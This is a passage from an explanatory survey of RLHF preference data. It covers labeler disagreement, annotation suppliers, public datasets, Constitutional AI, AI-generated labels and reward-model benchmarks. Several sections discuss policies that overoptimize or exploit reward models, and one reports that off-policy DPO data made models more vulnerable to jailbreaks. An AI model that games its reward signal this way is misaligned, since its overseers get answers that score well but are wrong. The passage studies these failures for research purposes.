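Collecting more labels doesn't remove differences in taste. If 60% of gardeners prefer the short tomato answer and 40% prefer the long one, more labels only make the estimate of 60% more precise. Training then exaggerates the majority's preference, as explained in the first section. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the ideal policy gives the short answer 98% of the time.

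Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They set aside cases where labelers had only slight preferences or called ties. In the remaining cases, labelers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. On 11% and 15%, respectively, people significantly preferred opposite answers. Three of the researchers then read 50 disagreements from each dataset and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one:

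- Length played a part in 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 disagreements.
- An unclear prompt played a part in 20% and 22%. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, and the other acted as one.
- Errors in an answer, which some labelers may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%.

The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), so the shares are rough estimates. Even so, carelessness doesn't look like the main cause.

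Reward models showed little sign of learning where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority label for each MultiPref comparison. It gave its favored answer about as high a chance of winning on comparisons that divided people as on those where they agreed. That chance averaged 79% when no labeler had opposed the majority, and was still 66% when most labelers had called a tie. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at telling these cases apart.

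Developers can train such a model only if they keep the individual labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing them because much disagreement reflects real differences in people's values. Nvidia originally released only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added each person's scores.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

So far, this account has assumed that labelers have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often they don't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

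- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone with no real preference, who responds because the task requires it.
- A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out at that moment.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a problem with the task, such as a labeler misreading it.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's own values or tastes.

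For evidence, the researchers looked in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with several language models, for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

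In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points.

Their main result comes from a score for how consistently each person rated prompts on one theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

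A score well below 1 means that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took their majority vote on whether it was harmful. Filtering out the less consistent people flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering made the labels stricter and more uniform.

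However, this score compares ratings of different prompts, and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. For example, one might be about removing your own address from the web and another about finding a stranger's. Someone who rates them 5 and 95 will look inconsistent even if their view is stable, while someone who rates both 90 will look consistent and have a higher average. The score may therefore partly reflect whether people judge the specific request or its topic, which could produce the 13-point gap even if nobody changed their mind.

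Some flips may also be due to chance, because replacing a few of five voters can change any close result. Using only the more consistent half flipped the result for 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. Comparing these numbers with the flips from a randomly chosen half would show how many are due to inconsistency.

A more general reply is that RLHF doesn't need people to be perfectly consistent. If someone picks A 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model can treat that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't help when a person has no preference at all, or when the wording of a prompt pushes people's answers in one direction. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

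RLHF usually relies on comparisons rather than scores for single items. Like scores, comparisons show some instability, though the evidence on them is limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" labels.

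Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labelers would produce a better reward model, so there is a stronger case for measuring consistency than for filtering on it. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items to measure consistency would add about 5% to the cost of labeling.

### Whose preferences count

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. OpenAI acknowledged that the contractors didn't represent everyone who would use the model.

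*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples that matched the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to language models and scored the answers, often on subjects where people's values differ. The dataset links each of its 68,371 scores to the profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether a disagreement follows age, country or stated values, which they can't do with a single majority label.

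Recruiting a wider range of people isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that leading models' answers varied much less than people's preferences. Suppose a user asks whether to move a parent into a nursing home, and both answers put the user's independence first. A labeler who puts family duty first can't express that preference by choosing either answer. The researchers used a sampling method that makes the answers to each prompt differ more, and standard training methods then learned diverse preferences better.

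Researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Meta recruited about 15,000 people in five countries for it, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The data includes English, Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian. Several people judged some of the same prompts and explained their choices, so researchers can compare their reasons as well as which responses they preferred.

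*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) took a cheaper approach, turning responses to an international survey of values into about 500,000 artificial comparisons representing people in 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged answers from models trained on this data to be more representative of their national values. However, the survey respondents never saw the answers they supposedly preferred, so the method depends on inferring their preferences correctly from their survey responses.

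### What annotators are for

Whether a developer needs a representative group depends on what it wants the labels to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different people and different checks:

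| Role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement between annotators a good check? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, as is agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No |
| Authority | A random, representative group | No |

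Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI favored applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's early RLHF work fits the evidence category better, since it mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement. Jury learning, a 2022 method, is an example of authority. It lets a developer choose which groups' judgments decide the outcome, and in what proportions.

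One objection to the authority account is that annotators work for the designers, who set the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that organizations can bind themselves to decisions made by others, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. To bind itself this way, the developer has to accept results it dislikes. A company that claims to follow the public's judgment but keeps overruling it may appear to share responsibility for the model's behavior while keeping control.

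Combining the roles can also distort the data. If a developer wants to learn a community's standards but removes annotators who disagree with its staff, it loses some of the views it set out to measure. Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For the tomato seedlings, experienced gardeners could judge whether burying the stem works, and a representative sample of users could say how long the answer should be. If an answer recommended a pesticide, trained labelers could check it against the company's policy. A single preference combines all these judgments, and the stored record doesn't show which one determined the choice.

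## Paid annotators, public datasets and AI models as sources of preference data

A developer can pay people to compare answers, download comparisons that someone else collected, or have an AI model judge the answers. The three sources differ greatly in price and in the errors they introduce. Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

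### What a contract buys

Developers usually buy human comparisons from a company that recruits and manages the annotators. The two sides agree on written instructions covering priorities and awkward cases, and the supplier then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. In Lambert's account, a typical contract lasts about six weeks and a small one costs around $500,000. The first batches show where annotators have misread the instructions, so developers discard more of the early data than the later data. They hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

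Timing causes much of the difficulty in buying preference data. Suppliers schedule their workers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and code, so a developer can't easily postpone. On-policy comparisons also need answers from the current model, so the model, training code and tests must all be ready when the first batch is due. An inexperienced team may reach the final weeks with no improvement and still have to pay for comparisons of answers from a model it doubts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a finished model.

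Another chapter of Lambert's book puts the price of one human comparison at at least $1, and sometimes more than $10. At $1 to $10 each, $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, and Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

### The companies that supply annotators

This demand helped suppliers grow quickly. Vinn and Hu (2025) of Reuters report in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* that Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its better-known rival Scale AI took in $870 million. They name RLHF as one reason for the demand. Surge reached that size in four years without outside investors, by using highly skilled contractors instead of large pools of low-wage workers.

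In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale in a deal that valued the company at nearly $29 billion, about twice its valuation a year earlier. Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI then planned to take their work elsewhere. They worried that Meta could learn their research priorities from the data they ordered.

Scale still grew. Scale AI (2026) described 2025 as its biggest revenue year, and Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, put its annual run rate (a recent period's revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $1 billion. Both statements fit Reuters' figure for 2024 better than the figure of more than $1.4 billion in Kourabi and Patel (2026), *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

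Mercor, a company founded in 2023, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. About two thirds of gross revenue goes to contractors' pay, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that summarized The Information's article.

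In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*), double its valuation in October 2025. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, also moved into AI training. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put its annualized revenue from this work at nearly $1 billion.

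### How much of the money still buys comparisons

Nobody has published reliable figures for what AI laboratories spend on preference data, or even on training data as a whole. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that spending on training data exceeded $10 billion in a single year, most of it from about five companies.

Available information about recent orders suggests that comparisons make up a shrinking share of them. Laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where a model practices tasks and receives a reward for finishing them. Scale AI has reported that nearly half of its new data training projects involve these environments. Kourabi and Patel put the price of an imitation website for such training at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price,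 two hundred would cost $4 million, as much as eight of the small preference contracts that Lambert describes.

Experts such as lawyers and doctors now write tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria, as well as judging answers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive describes the company's business as evaluation, post-training and practice environments. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such environments, earlier in 2026.

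The suppliers' growth since 2024 is therefore weak evidence about spending on comparisons. Comparisons probably make up a smaller share of the total than before, but the total is much larger, so spending on them could still have risen. The number of projects doesn't show whether it has, because one environment project may cost far more or far less than one preference contract.

### Public datasets

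Laboratories publish few of the comparisons they buy. Lambert notes that suppliers' standard terms often forbid releasing them. Laboratories also want secrecy because the prompts and instructions reveal what a company is trying to improve. Google moved away from Scale over the same concern. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

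Researchers without a large budget rely on a few public datasets, whose preference judgments were collected in different ways. Anthropic released HH-RLHF with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They asked for assistance in the "helpful" part and tried to provoke bad behavior in the "harmless" part, where they picked the *more* harmful answer so that the conversation would continue in that direction. The published data reverses those choices, marking the less harmful answer as preferred.

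The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses existing Reddit votes as preference data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*) took pairs of comments on the same post in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a higher score alone is poor evidence of a better comment. They therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so that extra time could not explain its higher score. People wrote all the answers in SHP, while models wrote those in HH-RLHF.

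Votes also come from Arena, a website that ranks chat models by letting visitors compare two anonymous answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. They cover more than 100 languages. Slightly over half are in English, and about a quarter concern code. Visitors could choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

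These votes need some care as training data. After voting, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, which both see the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. Google's Gemini models won less often in them, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer. Votes from later rounds therefore partly reflect how well a model follows up another model's answer.

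The table includes one dataset with no human judges, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Released | Size | Who judged | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 169,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers paid by Anthropic | Training a helpful and harmless assistant |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2023 | About 385,000 comparisons | Reddit users, by voting | Training reward models and automatic evaluators |
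| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, four scored answers each | GPT-4 | Training open models without human labels |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 40,000 comparisons | Paid annotators, three to five per comparison | Training general-purpose reward models |
| Arena votes | 2025 | 140,000 conversations | Visitors to the website | Ranking chat models; released for research |

HelpSteer3-Preference is the smallest set of human judgments in the table. It added careful labels in areas that older public data covered thinly, including science, programming and languages other than English. Its CC-BY-4.0 license lets anyone use the data commercially if they give credit. Nvidia's researchers had explained the need for such a license in their earlier HelpSteer2 paper. Companies such as OpenAI restrict what customers may do with their models' output, so a business can't freely train a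 competing product on labels from GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues used the new dataset, which is roughly a ninth the size of SHP, to train reward models that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two answers. The scores were about 10 points above the best earlier results, but the earlier reward models differed in more than their training data, so the new labels may not account for the whole gain.

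### Constitutional AI and the first AI labels

Researchers first used models as judges to reduce harmful answers without paying people to read large numbers of them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model that applied a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its own answer against one principle, and rewrites the answer. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and a principle drawn at random from 16, and must choose (A) or (B).

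The developer doesn't need to record only the winner. The judge, like any language model, gives "(A)" a probability, and the developer can use that number as the label. If p is the judge's probability for A, the reward model trains on this loss:

loss = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary loss from the first section. Otherwise, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.4 when the judge gives p = 0.6 and about 4.6 when it gives p = 0.99.

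When the researchers had the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, even though its choices were not that reliable. They got better behavior by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%. The reward model could still learn which answer the judge favored, but no single judgment could push the two answers' scores far apart.

The researchers called this second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. They trained the reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people. People also wrote the principles. In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful than ones trained on human harmlessness labels and about as helpful.

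Later work gave AI judges more of the labeling. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, Song (2026) describes a shift across the field from human judges to AI ones. Some methods use an off-the-shelf model for every kind of label. In others, known as self-rewarding methods, the policy judges its own answers as it trains.

### From four answers to a comparison

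UltraFeedback applied the idea to general chat data, and developers have since trained many open models on it or on data made the same way. Cui and colleagues gathered about 64,000 prompts from existing collections. For each prompt, they picked four models from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and had each write an answer.

GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty (including whether an answer admits uncertainty) and helpfulness. It worked through one criterion at a time, with a written description of each score, and gave its reasons. It also saw all four answers together, so that a 4 for one answer would mean the same as a 4 for another. For the question about tall tomato seedlings from the previous section, the scores might look like this:

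| Invented answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brighter light and deeper planting, in 50 words | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: the same advice in 300 words | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C: general advice on plant care | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| D: confident advice to keep them in the dark | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The last step turns scores into comparisons. One method uses every pair of answers with different scores, which gives six comparisons here and about 340,000 over the whole dataset. Another, which Lambert describes as simple and common, takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picks one of the other three at random as rejected. For the tomato prompt, this produces A over B, A over C or A over D, each with a probability of one third. A over D teaches the reward model to avoid bad gardening advice, while A over B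 teaches it only GPT-4's slight preference for the shorter answer.

Automation also makes it easy to repeat a mistake. Late in 2023 the data company Argilla noticed that some UltraFeedback answers had an overall score of 10 out of 10 but a harsh written critique. A popular version of the dataset already listed these answers as the preferred ones. Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate scores, which did not have the problem. It found the error only by reading individual records, which few people do with AI-generated datasets.

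A second weakness is that other models wrote the answers, so the data is not on-policy for the model being trained on it. The Tülu 3 team therefore ran a similar procedure with their own instruction-tuned model among those answering and GPT-4o as the judge. The final mixture for their 8-billion-parameter model had about 270,000 comparisons.

The source of the answers can also affect safety. *More Is Less* (2025) studied DPO training in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, generated the preferred answers and the model in training generated the rejected ones. Training on data from several models improved results on general tests, but it left models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, than training only on their own answers. This is probably because the two models' answers differ in style, so the model in training can lower its loss by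 imitating the stronger model's style without learning what makes an answer safe.

Developers can build some preference pairs without a human or AI judge. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. They can also build pairs from instructions that a program can check. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with "g". The developer asks a model for the poem once with that condition and once without it, then stores both poems under the prompt that includes the condition, marking the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

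### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the most direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the same small model in two ways, once with a reward model built on human labels and once with one built on labels from a larger language model. People then judged the results:

| Task and measure | Instruction tuning only | With human labels | With AI labels |
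|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the instruction-tuned model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the instruction-tuned model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two kinds of summaries directly, each won half the time. The judge in the main experiments was much larger than the model being trained, so some of its knowledge may have passed into the labels. But AI labels still helped when the judge was no larger than that model. The researchers estimated the cost at 6 cents per AI label and 67 cents per human one. The gap has since widened, and Lambert's book puts an AI label at less than 1 cent, or under $5,000 for 500,000 labels.

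Single labels from a model also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues used language models to simulate annotators at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. The simulated annotators matched the majority human choice 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a human annotator whose own vote was not counted in that majority.

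*AlpacaFarm* also found that a single GPT-4 judge was much more consistent than a group of people, a difference that agreement rates don't show. When the researchers trained policies on that judge's labels, they saw none of the overoptimization that appeared with human labels. To reproduce it, they had to combine several differently prompted judges and reverse a quarter of the labels at random. A team that tests a training method only on consistent AI labels could therefore conclude that it is safe to optimize heavily, then find that the method fails on human labels.

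A judge's consistency is valuable if the judge is right. Collecting more labels from a biased judge doesn't help, because the bias doesn't average out as random clicks do. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the reward model will score that answer about 0.85 higher, however many labels the developer collects.

Song's survey lists three such biases, along with a partial remedy for each:

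- Judges tend to favor answers from their own family of models. A developer can use a judge from a different family. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 sometimes graded its own answers.
- They favor longer answers. Developers can adjust the scores for length or limit what the judge takes into account.
- They favor the answer that comes first. Asking again with the order reversed cancels much of this, at twice the cost.

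People have biases too, and response length influenced a large share of the disagreements in the previous section. But the annotators in a group don't share all their biases, whereas a single model can repeat the same ones across a million labels. Using judges from several model families should therefore help, as long as they don't all favor the same things. Most of these models learned from similar text, and some learned from each other's output, so their judgments are less independent than you might expect from the number of models.

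### Dividing the work between people and models

Human and AI annotators make different mistakes, so a developer may do best to use each where it is stronger. Miranda, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), using about 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref that had both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any mixture of the two, then searched for the best mixture. Reward models trained on that mixture scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. The gain in best-of-n sampling was smaller, at 2 to 3%. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

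Skywork-Reward-V2 applied a similar division of labor to tens of millions of comparisons. Liu and colleagues started with a small set that people checked under a strict protocol, using search engines and AI models. Language models then labeled more comparisons, using the most similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the resulting data, found the kinds of comparisons it got wrong, and collected more labels for those.

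After several rounds, the team had reward models filter the public data without human involvement. One of these models, trained only on human-checked comparisons, served as a check on the others. This filtering cut the 40 million comparisons to 26 million.

Two of their tests show how much the filtering contributed. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 290,000 carefully selected comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million in an early version of the data. It still outscored the best earlier model with 70 billion parameters. In the second, they took the 14 million comparisons that had failed the filter, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each, and added them back. If the filter rejects a comparison because its label is wrong, the swap should make it useful. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks rose from about 86 to 88.6.

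That model scored 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench, above the 82.4% and 73.7% that Wang and colleagues reported two months earlier with human labels alone. The two teams started from different models and used very different amounts of data, so the gap doesn't measure the value of AI labels by themselves. In Liu and colleagues' tests, language models working without the human-checked examples improved the data very little.

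A small number of human judgments can guide a very large number of automatic ones, so careful annotation of each example matters more and errors do more harm. If the people who checked the first examples shared a preference for long answers, the AI judges would reproduce that preference in millions of labels, and a filter trained on the same examples would not remove them.

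## How reward models are tested

Errors in the comparisons carry over into the reward model, and reinforcement learning then passes them on to the policy. For example, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used a published reward model to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct explanation, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. Training a policy against this reward model would therefore encourage longer answers while doing almost nothing to encourage correct physics.

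Developers usually test a reward model by holding out some comparisons from the training data and counting how often the model agrees with the labelers' choices, as Meta did for Llama 2. This test rarely exposes a bias learned from the training data, because the held-out comparisons come from the same labelers and cover the same kinds of answers. If the labelers tended to pick longer answers, a reward model that has learned to reward length will do well on the held-out data too.

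The resulting accuracy is also hard to interpret, because disagreement among labelers limits how high it can go. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts that limit at 60% to 70% on older test sets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Some datasets, including UltraFeedback, came with no test set.

One direct way to test candidate reward models is to train a policy against each and measure how good the policy becomes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consider this the real test but too slow and expensive to run routinely. Researchers therefore built benchmarks that take minutes to run. These benchmarks are useful for choosing a reward model only if their scores predict how good the trained policy will be.

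### Counting correct rankings

A reward-model benchmark is a list of prompts, each with one better answer and one or more worse ones. The worse answers are normally ranked lower for a definite reason, such as a factual error or a bug. The reward model scores every answer separately and gets the prompt right if the better answer has the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of prompts it gets right.

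With one worse answer, a reward model that scores at random is right half the time. With three worse answers, each of the four is equally likely to come first, so chance accuracy is 25%. (Multiplying three 50% chances would give 12.5%, but the three comparisons aren't independent. An answer that has already beaten two rivals probably has a high score, so it will probably beat the third.)

RewardBench, the first of these benchmarks, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. Many of its chat pairs set a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's against one from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model can get these right by recognizing how strong models write. The leading reward model in the paper scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat section. Later in 2024, Frick and colleagues found that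 among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with a harder test of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. The team also removed prompts that appear in any of twenty common tests of language models. If a reward-model benchmark shares prompts with the tests later used on the policy, the two sets of scores may agree only because of the overlap.

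| Domain | Prompts | Better answer | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added condition, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the condition |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach a wrong one |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request, at least in part | Comply with it |
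| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Wrong answers |

The team confirmed the rankings differently for each type of prompt. For factuality, it kept a prompt only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed about 30% of the prompts. Some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to add subtle errors, but reward models detected these more often than errors that models made unprompted. For precise instructions, a program checked whether each answer met the condition, and all four answers came from the same model so that their general quality would be similar. People checked every math example.

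In most domains, each prompt has one better answer and three worse ones. Prompts in the Ties domain can have several right answers, such as one that asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the reward model passes because green is 1.6 points ahead of brown and only 0.4 behind red. If green scored 1.2, the ranking would still be correct, but training would push the policy harder toward saying "red" than toward avoiding "brown".

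The final score is the plain average of the six domains. Small differences within a domain mean little, since a score of 70% on 183 math prompts has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The best in the team's table was the 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2, at 84.1%. It also ranked first on precise instructions, but with only 66.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge, with 61.9%.

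### How the other benchmarks differ

Three other benchmarks are in wide use. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model. Its 1,327 prompts come from existing tests. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so recognizing the stronger model doesn't help. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in three of them the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In 2024 a leading reward model scored 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on those three, below the 50% expected from guessing. In 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 96.0% overall, which leaves RM-Bench little room to separate the best models. This was a different 8-billion-parameter model from the one in the same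 series that scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2.

JudgeBench also pairs right answers with wrong ones, on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was designed for LLM judges, language models that compare other models' answers, but it can also test reward models. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following, with 32 answers to each from a single model. A program can mark these answers right or wrong, so the researchers can measure how well the reward model chooses as the number of answers rises from 1 to 32. On the coding questions, many reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from, which is a small-scale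 case of overoptimization.

Arena votes record which answers people like, while RewardBench 2 mostly tests for correctness. Malik and colleagues avoided votes because they didn't want to treat subjective preferences as a training target. But a developer who wants users to enjoy the answers needs to know those preferences, and can collect new votes as tastes and models change.

The choice of benchmark may matter less than these differences suggest. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) But three of the 17 models were very poor, and a few such outliers can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks rank the good models differently.

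### Do the scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Tülu 3, with each of the 17 reward models. They averaged the policy's scores on nine standard tests; the average before PPO was 54.1. They also used each reward model for best-of-n sampling, picking one of 16 answers from the starting policy. The best-of-n figures come from a different set of tests, so the last two columns below aren't comparable with each other.

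| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched to the policy, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tülu 3, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

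The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. Training with one that scored 6.1%, far below chance, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Among the nine strong matched models, though, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points, while policy scores after training varied by 1.2 points. The model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the highest policy score, 60.7. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

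One likely reason is that the policy had little room to improve. All nine results are close to the 60.3 that Tülu 3 reached with DPO on similar data, so the policy and the prompts may have set the limit. How the team chose its results may also have hidden some differences. For each reward model, the team tried several training settings and reported the best version of the policy saved during training. If a policy started to exploit a reward model late in training, the team would have chosen an earlier version, and the table would not show the damage.

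Benchmark scores correlate at 0.87 with best-of-n results across 113 reward models, a much stronger relationship than with reinforcement learning results. This is likely because the reward model picks the best of a fixed set of answers in both the benchmark and best-of-n, so a mistake affects only one answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to repeat the mistake, and its later answers may be unlike any in the benchmark.

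Even for best-of-n, the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones better than it ranks the good ones. The correlation across the nine strong matched models is 0.71, but it falls to about 0.35 without the weakest of them.

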